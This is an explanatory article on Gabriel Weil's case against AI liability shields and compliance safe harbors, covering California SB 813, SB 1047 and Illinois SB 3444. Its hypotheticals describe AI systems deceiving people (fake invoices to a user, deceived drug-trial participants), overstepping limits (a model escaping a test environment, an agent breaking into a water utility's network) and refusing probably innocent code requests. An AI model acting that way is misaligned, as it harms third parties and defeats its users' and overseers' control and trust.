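# Gabriel Weil's opposition to AI liability shields and compliance safe harbors

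## Tort liability for AI harms and why Weil wants it kept alongside regulation

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States it is mostly state law, made largely by judges deciding individual cases. It already covers companies that develop artificial intelligence. Lawmakers have proposed several measures to narrow that coverage, often by giving some protection from lawsuits to developers that follow a safety standard or hold a certificate from an approved private body. Any rule that blocks or weakens suits against a developer is a liability shield, and a shield that the developer earns by meeting stated conditions is called a safe harbor.

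Gabriel Weil, who argues against these bargains, is an associate professor of law at Touro University and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, according to the speaker's note in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). He also works with state legislators, including the sponsors of bills in Rhode Island (SB 358) and New York that would make developers liable for some harms even if they took care to prevent them.

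### Negligence, products liability and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Weil explained its elements in *Liability for AI Harms*, a 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury both in fact and closely enough for the law to assign responsibility, and that the injury is real (normally physical). The duty does not depend on a contract. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. That includes third parties, meaning people harmed by an AI system who neither use it nor have a contract with its developer.

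Products liability applies to goods sold commercially. It is strictest for manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from its design. The AI equivalent would be a copy of a model shipped with the wrong parameters, which is not the main worry about AI. AI cases would mostly concern design defects, where the usual question is whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this test comes close to negligence in practice. It is also uncertain whether software counts as a product. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly resolved the point, and that ordinary negligence was the only tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers.

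Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, however much care they took. Courts impose it on a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil thinks they should add the training and release of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. He does not expect them to do so unprompted, because judges will find it strange to classify a kind of software development as abnormally dangerous. He mainly wants strict liability for cases where a system harms a third party by doing something its user neither wanted nor could have foreseen. He would not make the maker of a self-driving car pay for every crash when human drivers do not.

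Weil wants to go beyond negligence because he expects courts to apply it narrowly. He observes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. He expects courts in AI cases to look, similarly, for an off-the-shelf technique that a reasonable developer would have used and that would have prevented the injury. If AI safety research has produced no such technique, the injured person loses, and the court never considers whether the developer should have released the system at all.

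Ramakrishnan disputes this, arguing that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself count as carelessness. Courts can hold that someone breaches the duty of care by engaging in an activity that nobody can do without unreasonable danger to others. Judges are lenient about needless car trips because social norms tolerate them, but no such norm covers the release of a potentially dangerous AI system. Courts have only begun to hear the first lawsuits over general-purpose models, so they have not settled which reading is correct.

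The disagreement affects how much a liability shield would take away. On Weil's narrow reading, a developer that takes customary precautions has little to fear from negligence claims even without a shield. Ramakrishnan's broader reading would expose the same developer to considerably more liability, so a shield would remove more. Weil's objection to shields is therefore strongest if he is wrong about how courts will apply negligence, or if legislatures adopt the strict liability he favors.

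### What compliance is worth in court

Breaking a safety law hurts a defendant in a lawsuit more than obeying one helps. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the field, a person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Courts treat compliance only as evidence of reasonable care, which a jury may reject. Critics of the tort system pressed for a rule giving compliance more weight in product cases, but the drafters of the Restatement's volume on products liability declined to write one.

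Commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, Weil and Arnold (2025) pointed out that a developer can already cite its compliance with good practice as evidence of reasonable care. A careful company thus gets credit for its conduct without a safe harbor. A safe harbor adds protection in cases where a jury would have found the conduct inadequate despite that evidence.

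The classic authority on private standards and industry habits is a shipping case, *The T. J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have brought weather warnings in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had followed the trade's usual practice. In a passage that Whitney reprints for an economics course, Judge Learned Hand (1932) wrote on appeal that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

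The case supports Weil on private certification because it held that an industry's own practice does not settle what counts as reasonable. It helps less with the harder problem of precautions that have not yet been invented. The tug owner was liable for lacking a radio that was cheap, reliable and already on sale, which is the sort of off-the-shelf precaution Weil expects courts to look for.

Legislators can give developers varying degrees of legal protection for compliance. The weakest is a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes that a compliant developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. Plaintiffs in negligence cases must prove carelessness anyway, so the strength of the presumption depends on how much evidence the statute requires to overcome it. An affirmative defense is stronger. The developer must raise it and prove compliance, but a complete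 defense then defeats the claim even if the plaintiff shows that a careful company would have done more. Full immunity bars the claim regardless of the evidence of carelessness. California's SB 813, which covers privately certified developers, and Illinois's SB 3444, which covers developers with published safety plans, both offer protection of this general kind.

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, can restrict tort liability the most, since neither a state's courts nor its legislature can then restore the claim. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) treats it as separate from the compliance defense, and Congress can use it without requiring developers to comply with anything. In a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil warned that even when a statute does not mention preemption, judges sometimes infer it from a regulatory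 scheme that they think conflicts with tort law or occupies the whole field. He proposes a savings clause, a provision stating that the new statute does not displace tort claims.

### The argument against trading lawsuits for compliance

Weil is fairly relaxed about contracts that limit what users can recover, because customers can compare AI products, negotiate terms and change supplier, and a developer whose product hurts its customers loses business. Third parties have none of these options. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends out phishing emails, runs up charges on stolen identities and shows the user fake invoices from a legitimate company. The victims never chose the system, and the user was not careless. Economists call the victims' losses an externality because the price of the product does not include them,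 which gives the company too little reason to prevent them. Lawsuits make the company bear that cost, which a liability shield that binds third parties would prevent.

Regulation could in principle serve the same purpose if regulators knew what to require, but Weil doubts that they do. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems reliably safe, and most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. A rule has to specify precautions in advance, whereas liability lets the developer choose them and postpones judgment until after an accident, when a court has more facts. Weil still supports basic model testing and transparency requirements, provided that they do not displace tort law.

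Any list of required precautions will therefore be incomplete, and if complying with the list shields a company from liability, tort law gives it no reason to do anything the list omits. Weil and Arnold add that it would be historically unusual to grant such protection in return for measures as light as transparency and outside verification. They also note that insurance cannot replace the lost incentive, because a company that nobody can sue has no liability to insure and its premiums would no longer track the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who disagree with Weil about much else, also worry that conditional shields could "ossify" safety practice in a field where it is still unclear what safety requires.

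Companies have other motives for care, including their reputations, but litigation strengthens those motives too. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational harm from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they lose. He also identifies a problem that Weil does not address. The fear of being sued can discourage a developer from investigating its own models, since a written record of dangers helps a future plaintiff. A safe harbor conditional on testing and disclosure might correct that. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a milder approach that might also work, in which legislatures either require the investigation or provide that it counts as evidence of care.

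Weil's last argument is that liability is politically easier to enact than costly rules because it requires less consensus about how dangerous AI is, a question on which informed people disagree by orders of magnitude. A developer that thinks the risk of its system misbehaving is negligible should expect to pay almost nothing, and if the risk is large, the expected bill is larger too. This helps in getting a law passed, but it is less effective as deterrence, because a developer that is confident and wrong will not feel threatened until an accident has happened. Weil acknowledges this problem and looks to insurers to address it.

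### An invented example

A safety measure that no standard requires might cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion harm to third parties from 1% to 0.5%. If the developer adopted it, the expected harm would fall from $10 million to $5 million, leaving society $3 million better off.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whenever it occurs. It adopts the safety measure because spending $2 million saves it an expected $5 million in liability.

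Under negligence, the decision depends on whether a court would find it careless to skip the measure. The test named after Judge Hand says it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would avert, and $2 million is less than $5 million. But courts seldom have such figures, as Weil told Cognitive Revolution, and they may not consider a measure that no standard mentions part of reasonable care. Assume for simplicity that a developer found careless pays for the whole accident, while one that adopted the measure pays nothing. The expected cost of skipping the measure is then $10 million times the chance that a court would object, so adopting it is cheaper if that chance is above 20%. If victims must also prove that the measure would have stopped this particular accident, the threshold rises to 40%. A rebuttable presumption makes it less likely that a court will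 object, which lowers the expected cost of skipping the measure.

Under immunity the developer pays nothing either way. It keeps its $2 million, and strangers carry an extra $5 million of expected harm.

If the developer has only $200 million in assets, bankruptcy caps its loss. It is then partly judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court would award and is not fully deterred by them. Under strict liability, adopting the measure reduces its expected loss from $2 million to $1 million. That saving is less than the measure's cost, so the developer skips it even without a liability shield. Negligence does somewhat better here, a point Ramakrishnan makes against strict liability for catastrophic harms. A careful firm owes nothing under negligence, so adopting the measure can save up to $2 million, though in this example that only just equals the cost.

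Because of this gap, Weil adds punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, and compulsory insurance. After a near miss, he would make the developer pay for the catastrophe it risked. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might deceive 100 people into taking part, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. If a jury found that deployment carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, it would value that risk at $2 billion, and each plaintiff would receive a further $20 million. Insurance would work earlier, because a developer required to carry $1 billion of cover should see its premium fall by about $5 million if it adopts the $2 million measure and the insurer can verify it.

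### Gap-filler or centerpiece

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave tort law a smaller role in their 2024 article. They wanted it to fill the gap until meaningful regulation arrives and support that regulation afterwards, but they would choose regulation if they could have only one. Their reasons were that victims may be unable to trace an injury to a particular model, that the largest harms exceed any company's ability to pay, and that legal doctrine takes years or decades to develop. They also argued that the developers most eager to release may be the ones that most underrate the danger, and that strict liability could suppress uses of AI whose benefits go largely to people other than the developer.

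*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) replied that most of these defects have remedies within tort law. Courts can use punitive damages to address harms too large to compensate. Legislatures can set liability rules in advance, without waiting for test cases, and can require insurance so that a more cautious insurer checks an overconfident developer. Weil would have governments subsidize the benefits to others directly and still make developers pay for the harm. He also argued that the complaint about ignorance applies to regulators, who must estimate the same risks as a jury when deciding how strict to be, but earlier and with less evidence.

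Courts would have difficulty adopting the proposal on punitive damages. Existing doctrine requires malice or recklessness, and judges resist awards that are a high multiple of the compensation; in the drug-trial example the multiple is 200. Ramakrishnan set out a different weakness in the answer on subsidies in 2026. A general subsidy does not change how a developer reasons about a single request. If a user asks for computer code that is probably innocent but could be misused, a developer strictly liable for the misuse will still want its model to refuse. Only a subsidy for that particular capability would offset this incentive, and he doubts that any legislature could design one. This is a serious objection to strict liability for misuse, but it has less bearing on Weil's main target, AI systems that cause harm on their own.

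Weil's position on shields is much closer to that of van der Merwe and colleagues than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that compliance should count as evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues reject a broad, unconditional shield but leave open a conditional one, as a possible way to balance innovation against safety that needs more study. Weil considers even a conditional shield a mistake where it binds third parties.

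In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) acknowledges that liability cannot solve every problem. His first example is safety research. A safety discovery helps every developer, but whoever makes it captures little of the value, so companies will underfund the work even if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause. He suggests prizes and public subsidies. No one could bring a tort suit over election interference, or against a developer for publishing findings that led its rivals to rush. Companies may move to countries with weaker rules, and governments that run AI systems themselves respond more to politics than to damages.

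Weil concedes that his proposed punitive damages can deter catastrophes only if smaller accidents of the same kind come first, and often. He calculates that with 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, the awards could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten, they would probably fail to deter the most extreme risks. If these accidents turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before an AI system is released, as it is for new drugs.

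## California SB 813: protection from lawsuits for privately certified AI

Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 813 in California in February 2025. The bill proposed a voluntary scheme that would give AI developers protection in court if their systems met the standards of an approved private certifier. It became law in September 2026 without that protection. Weil objected to the bill in the summer of 2025, when it still included the protection.

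### How certification and the shield would have worked

The 2025 bill called its certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs. A private body applying to become one would send the state Attorney General a plan for auditing AI models and applications, handling dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and decertifying systems that fell short. After considering the plan, the staff's qualifications and the body's independence from the AI industry, the Attorney General could designate the body an MRO for three years. The MRO would then apply its own standards. The Attorney General could revoke the designation, for instance if a certified system caused significant harm, but could not modify the plan.

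The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill's March 26 version, pointed out gaps in this oversight. Applicants would audit their own independence, and the bill did not define how independent they had to be. Fathom, the bill's nonprofit sponsor, estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify.

The March version made certification an affirmative defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct, if the system was certified when the injury happened. The committee's staff called this "near total immunity" and noted that it protected deployers as well as developers. In their example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could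 recover nothing from the company or the developer. Deployers would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because what they learned might help prove intent.

McNerney agreed to weaken the shield, and the committee approved the bill 10 to 0. The new text, from May, protected only developers and gave them a rebuttable presumption of due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary" to it. Read literally, this was a low bar, so the text would have done little to limit injured people's claims. An expert's testimony that a careful company would have run one more test might have been enough for the case to go ahead as an ordinary negligence suit.

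The bill then went to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, whose analysts warned that costs to the state Department of Justice could be significant. On May 12, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026*, the committee placed the bill on its suspense file, which holds bills while the committee considers their cost. SB 813 did not move again until January 2026.

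### The case for private regulators

SB 813 draws on an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls regulatory markets. In 2019 she and Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, proposed it as a model for AI safety. She explained it alongside Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*. Under her proposal, government would decide how much risk society will accept, and private regulators would compete to work out what companies must do to stay within that limit. Hadfield thinks legislatures, courts and agencies are too slow for this technical work and too far from the information it requires.

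Freedman drew on his experience running Colorado's introduction of legal cannabis. Officials did not foresee how edible products would appear, but they coped because they could revise the rules. He argued that companies treat fixed rules imposed from above as a minimum and hand them to a compliance department, which meets the formal requirements while the rest of the business carries on as before. He expected companies to aim higher if independent experts kept redefining good practice.

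Fathom's *Open Letter* to California lawmakers, published on April 21, 2025, called SB 813 "the most responsive, well-designed model yet." The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with others who acknowledged that they might disagree about AI policy. The bill still contained the March defense on that date, so the signatories backed its most protective form.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) made the most detailed argument for the exchange. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom, but the shield he proposed was narrower than the one in the March bill. It covered only harm from users misusing a model, and a developer would lose it by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball left out self-driving cars and robots, which he thought existing law handled reasonably well. He also accepted that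 a developer should probably be liable if its model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding people.

Ball argues for protecting developers against misuse claims by comparing AI to older infrastructure. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody holds a power company responsible for what criminals do with electricity. He thinks AI needs this protection even more, because negligence liability depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable. Almost everything people do requires intelligence, so it is hard to name a misuse that the developer of a human-level system could not have foreseen. He also expects plaintiffs to sue the richest defendant instead of the most culpable. His example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone harmed by Manus would find Anthropic the easiest target, even if Anthropic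 had contributed little to the harm.

The comparison with electricity works better against strict liability than against negligence. Negligence depends on what precautions were available, and a power company has few ways of telling whether a customer is using electricity to commit a crime. AI developers have more control. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to manipulate among the safeguards that only developers can take responsibility for. Weil left misuse out of the strict liability bills he helped write, partly because opponents can easily compare AI developers to power companies. He would still let victims of misuse sue for negligence, but Ball's safe harbor would block those suits unless the developer was grossly negligent or reckless.

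### What Weil objected to

Weil did not object to certification as a guide for customers. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he said he would find SB 813 fairly unobjectionable if users chose a system because they trusted its certifier and knowingly gave up the right to sue. Watchdogs could expose a shoddy MRO, and its clients would lose business. But every version of the bill's shield also applied to lawsuits by third parties, who had no say in the choice of certifier and whom an MRO would earn nothing by protecting.

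Weil gave two reasons to doubt that protecting users would also protect everyone else. First, their interests can conflict. A self-driving car must sometimes choose between a small risk to its passengers and a larger one to other people on the road, and most buyers will prefer the car that favors them. Second, even when their interests align, users can have far less at stake than everyone else combined. Weil compared this to climate change, where a driver bears roughly one eight-billionth of the harm from the car's emissions. A certifier that considered only users would ask for some precautions against a large-scale disaster, but far too few.

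The car example counts only against SB 813, because the bill covered all AI applications and Ball's paper excluded them. The point about scale applies to both, and perhaps more strongly to Ball's plan, since a user who uses a model to commit a crime usually hurts somebody else.

Weil expected certifiers to compete on leniency because companies would want a certificate for the legal protection and would look for the weakest standards their customers would tolerate. The Judiciary Committee's staff had also warned in April of a "race to the bottom" among MROs that depended on developers for business.

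He also doubted that government could supervise the certifiers well. The MRO model needs safety to be too hard for government to measure directly but clear enough for it to judge the certifiers. When regulators can measure the result directly, as with a power station's emissions per kilowatt-hour, they can leave the choice of equipment to the operator, and a private certifier would add little. But if nobody can tell whether an AI system is safe, officials cannot tell whether a certifier's standards are good enough. Weil thought the right conditions for the model were possible but saw no strong evidence for them.

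Hadfield's argument suggests a benefit of private certifiers that this reasoning leaves out: they could update rules faster than a government, which might be too slow even if it could measure safety. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge certifiers by results, such as the number of injuries involving the systems they cover. That could work for common harms like fraud, but it would give no warning about a certifier whose clients were running a small risk of catastrophe. Until results were available, officials would have had little evidence for judging certifiers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which technology and business groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" and without comprehensive standards. The groups had a motive to say this because they were opposing another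 auditing bill, but their description supports Weil's doubts.

Overall, Weil judged the bill "as introduced in California" to be "net negative." That is a fair judgment of the March text, which would have left the pedestrian's family with no claim, but it is harder to defend for the May text. Weil acknowledged that some versions of the shield were weaker than others, but he described third parties as unable to sue, and under the May text's presumption they could have sued and often won. A weak shield also reduces the pressure on certifiers to be lenient, because companies have less reason to shop for a certificate that does little for them in court.

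### Strict oversight and mission-driven certifiers

Ball designed a safeguard against lenient certifiers. If a company's model causes a major harm because its certifier was lax, the government can revoke the certifier's license, and every other company that certifier approved then loses protection too. Careful developers would therefore avoid certifiers known to be lenient.

Ball himself calls this a blunt instrument. Officials may hesitate to use it because it punishes companies that did nothing wrong, and it applies only after serious misconduct has come to light. Also, the defense in the March bill depended on whether the system was certified at the time of the injury, so revoking an MRO's designation afterwards would not have restored the claims of people already hurt.

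The alternative is to screen certifiers strictly at the start. The spring 2025 amendments moved in that direction by requiring the Attorney General to set conflict-of-interest rules and baseline requirements for MRO plans. Weil answered that strict screening returns the hardest part of the job to government. If safety depends on the Attorney General's judgment of each certifier, competition among certifiers contributes much less.

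Backers also reply that the organizations willing to become MROs would care about the public and take extreme risks seriously without a financial reason to. Nathan Labenz, who hosted both interviews, put this argument to Weil, who accepted that some might but thought they would struggle to find clients if the Attorney General also approved more lenient rivals. Fathom estimates that only a handful of bodies could qualify. That would make a race to the bottom less likely, but also the competition that Hadfield and Ball expect to produce better rules.

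### Lay juries and the evidence on deterrence

Supporters of a shield can also argue that the lawsuits it would block do little good. Ball made this case in two essays in early 2025. The first, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, opens with Dewayne Johnson, a California school groundskeeper who was soaked in the weedkiller Roundup when a hose broke in 2014. Doctors diagnosed non-Hodgkin lymphoma a few months later, and Johnson sued the manufacturer, Monsanto. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million, which fell to $21 million after appeals. Ball counts 154,000 further Roundup suits and says the litigation has cost the company more than $10 billion in total. He maintains that there is almost no evidence that exposure on this scale causes cancer, and he notes that the federal Environmental Protection Agency considers the chemical unlikely to be a carcinogen. He asks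 why jurors should be able to find dangers in products that specialist regulators have judged safe.

The Roundup litigation supports deferring to an established agency more than it supports SB 813. In Ball's account, the dispute was over whether the product caused the disease. A presumption of due care would have left that question with the jury. The March defense would have ended such a case, but because of a certificate from a new private body with no track record. Johnson was also a user of the product rather than a bystander, and so resembles the people whose claims Weil would be most willing to limit.

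Ball is also skeptical that liability makes companies safer. He says the evidence is mixed on how many lives strict liability has saved. In the second essay, also on Hyperdimensional, he writes that empirical evidence suggests liability only weakly encourages companies to guard against catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. He names no study for either claim.

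Ball's figures are about cost. He estimates that victims receive roughly half of the money awarded in tort cases, with lawyers and administration taking most of the rest. The federal program that compensates people for vaccine injuries without a tort suit delivers about 85% of its money to them. He also reports that medical malpractice insurance premiums rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. These figures are good reasons to think that tort law compensates people inefficiently, but they do not show whether the threat of a lawsuit changes what a company does. Testing that would require comparing accident rates where liability was stronger and weaker.

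If Ball's claim about catastrophes is correct, it weakens Weil's hope that liability can prevent them, but it also creates a problem for the exchange Ball proposes. Companies that ignore the prospect of catastrophic liability will not submit to audits to escape it. They might accept audits to escape smaller, more frequent lawsuits, but those are the lawsuits most likely to be influencing their behavior already.

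### Weil's compromise

Weil suggested two changes that might have won his support. The shield would cover only harm to users, and developers without a certificate would face strict liability. He said the bill's backers had shown some openness to strict liability, though he did not think it was ever added to the bill. He was also willing to see the state require certification, or reward it with something other than legal protection.

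Weil thought a shield limited to claims by users could still attract developers, because most of the liability they worry about involves users. He cited the suit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a Florida boy. But Ball wanted protection from claims by people whom users harm, and Weil's shield would cover claims by the users themselves, so the two hardly overlap. Developers already have some protection from users' claims. Ball notes that software companies disclaim liability in their terms of service, although he expects courts to become less willing to uphold these disclaimers for AI. Even with the March shield, which covered claims by anyone, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill, complaining among other things that it kept industry out of the MROs.

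Strict liability for uncertified developers would give them a much stronger incentive to get certified, but it would bring back part of the problem that Weil identified. Under his compromise, certified developers would be liable to third parties only for negligence, so even a lenient certificate would still be worth having. Unlike under SB 813, third parties would keep every claim they have today, so a poor certifier could deprive them only of the added protection of strict liability.

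### The law that passed

McNerney rewrote the bill in January 2026. A new state commission took over the Attorney General's role, and the certifiers became independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7. By June 16, the bill said the commission would publish two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and another for systems that went well beyond it. Auditors would assess AI systems against these standards, and the most expert auditors could qualify as IVOs. The bill no longer gave developers any immunity, defense or presumption for passing an audit. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a sentence on how courts should treat audits, and that sentence remained in the final act.

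Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer includes the commission. Instead, the act gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set the requirements for becoming an IVO. It does not require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under the act's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

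Weil has no recorded comment on the final version. That version's rule on audits is close to the existing law on compliance that he and Arnold defended in 2025. The rule does not favor either side, so a plaintiff could presumably use it too, for example by showing that a developer ignored an auditor's warnings.

The act lets IVOs accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess but forbids payment that depends on the result. A developer could still choose the auditor it expects to be most lenient, but a lenient audit would now give it only evidence that the other side can challenge.

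Fathom was still sponsoring the bill in July 2026, after the liability shield had been removed, so it evidently thought private verification was worthwhile without one. It is unknown whether developers will pay for audits without that protection. In 2025, the Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested that gaining the trust of customers and government purchasers might be enough of an incentive.

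## Illinois SB 3444 and other offers of protection for published safety plans

California's 2025 private certification plan required developers to satisfy an outside body before they gained protection from lawsuits. SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill, would have protected developers that wrote and published their own safety plans. Weil's objections to using a list of precautions to decide when developers pay date from an earlier California bill, SB 1047.

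### SB 1047 and the California working group

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied mainly to AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no model had yet reached. A developer could comply by certifying that it had reasonably ruled out hazardous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or commit a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Otherwise, the developer had to adopt safeguards, including a kill switch, industry best practices and a written protocol giving "reasonable assurance" against critical harms.

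In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) called the bill an important first step and its rules reasonable. He objected that it made developers liable only for failing to take the listed precautions. A developer that reasonably and in good faith judged its model harmless would not have violated the statute, even if that judgment was wrong. If a developer adopted the safeguards, the state Attorney General would have had to prove them inadequate, which is extremely hard when nobody has thought of anything better. Weil wanted the bill to add strict liability, compulsory insurance that increased with a model's hazardous capabilities, and punitive damages that reflected the risk of uninsurable disasters.

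Weil criticized SB 1047 for adding too little liability. A developer that complied with the statute could still face an ordinary negligence suit, so the bill was not a shield. The version that reached Governor Newsom required "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). That duty would have been largely familiar to the courts from negligence law. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science," and asked three experts to prepare a report.

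Their working group published a draft in March 2025, and Weil and Arnold sent comments in April. The draft suggested that encouraging insurance might lead companies to take account of the harm they cause to others. Weil and Arnold asked the group to add that this effect depends on clear liability rules, especially for harm to people who are not users. They also wanted the draft to state that transparency and outside evaluation do not by themselves justify removing tort law.

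Weil and Arnold compared AI risk to climate change. The science has been reasonably clear for decades, but companies kept selling fossil fuels because other people bear most of the damage. A carbon price would make the companies pay for it. Nobody can measure an AI system's risk well enough to tax it in advance, so Weil and Arnold would have courts make developers pay for harm after it occurs. They thought the case for liability was particularly strong for extreme risks because catastrophes are rare and easy to recognize, so liability for them should not produce many doubtful lawsuits.

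The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), kept the sentence on insurance unchanged. It also kept a claim that outside risk assessment could have realigned the incentives of fossil fuel companies, though Weil and Arnold had wanted it to credit policies like carbon pricing instead. The group did clarify that the safe harbors it discussed were for outside researchers, not AI companies. The report therefore can't be read as endorsing shields for developers, but it doesn't include the warning against them that Weil and Arnold had requested. The group received more than 60 submissions and summarized them without names, so it is unclear whether Weil and Arnold's submission prompted the clarification.

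Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, complained that the report did not substantively consider liability. Harris had been one of the draft's expert reviewers. The report does discuss lawsuits in its history of the tobacco industry, where litigation exposed what companies knew about smoking and ended in a 1998 settlement, under which they paid an estimated $200 billion or more over the next 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that openness about safety helps companies avoid such litigation. The same history supports Weil and Arnold, because lawsuits were needed to reveal what the companies knew.

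Bommasani and colleagues also expected companies with robust safety practices to face less exposure to lawsuits if they published their safety information and outsiders verified it. That can already happen under ordinary negligence law. SB 3444 would have guaranteed protection by statute without requiring outside verification.

### What SB 3444 offered and required

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a "frontier model." A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 operations or its computing cost exceeded $100 million.

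The developer of such a model would not be liable for "critical harms," meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield would therefore not cover a billion-dollar cyberattack that a human criminal directed with a model's help. It also would not protect a developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

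To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it until the model's release. The protocol would summarize how the developer tests for critical harms, what level of danger would lead it to act, what precautions it takes, how it guards unreleased models against theft, and how it monitors models in use. When releasing a model, the developer would also publish a transparency report summarizing its test results and its response to any risks it found. It could redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information.

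These conditions set almost no minimum level of safety. A developer must state in its protocol "whether and how" outsiders will assess the model, so it could state that none will. It has to follow the protocol only before release, so a developer that later neglected the monitoring it had promised would keep its protection unless the neglect was reckless.

The bill would also waive the requirement for both documents if the developer did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated. Weil had objected to a similar provision in SB 1047, which excused reasonable mistakes about a model's dangers. Under SB 1047, such a mistake meant only that the developer had not violated the statute, but under SB 3444 it could also prevent victims from suing for negligence.

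A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework would also qualify a developer. California and New York already had laws on frontier AI safety, so Illinois might have given up its residents' right to sue in return for documents that developers were already producing.

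### A careless disaster under the bill

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to plan deliveries. The agent's developer has published the required documents and followed its safety protocol. The protocol is too general to mention a standard restriction that keeps agents out of other organizations' computers, and the developer's engineers forget to apply it. While working unsupervised, the agent breaks into a water utility's network to look for road closures and disables the water treatment. The contaminated water makes 150 people seriously ill, at an average cost of $4 million each, or $600 million in total. The developer was negligent, because a reasonable company would have applied the restriction, but not reckless, because nobody there knew it was missing.

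Under existing law, the victims could sue the developer. If they proved that it was careless and that the restriction would have prevented the break-in, the developer and its insurers would owe them $600 million. Under SB 3444, the developer would owe nothing, because an unsupervised agent seriously injured more than 100 people by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The victims could still sue the freight company or the utility. If both had taken reasonable care, the victims and whoever covers their medical bills would bear the loss.

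If the agent had seriously injured only 99 people at the same average cost, the developer would have owed $396 million, but with a 100th serious injury it would have owed nothing.

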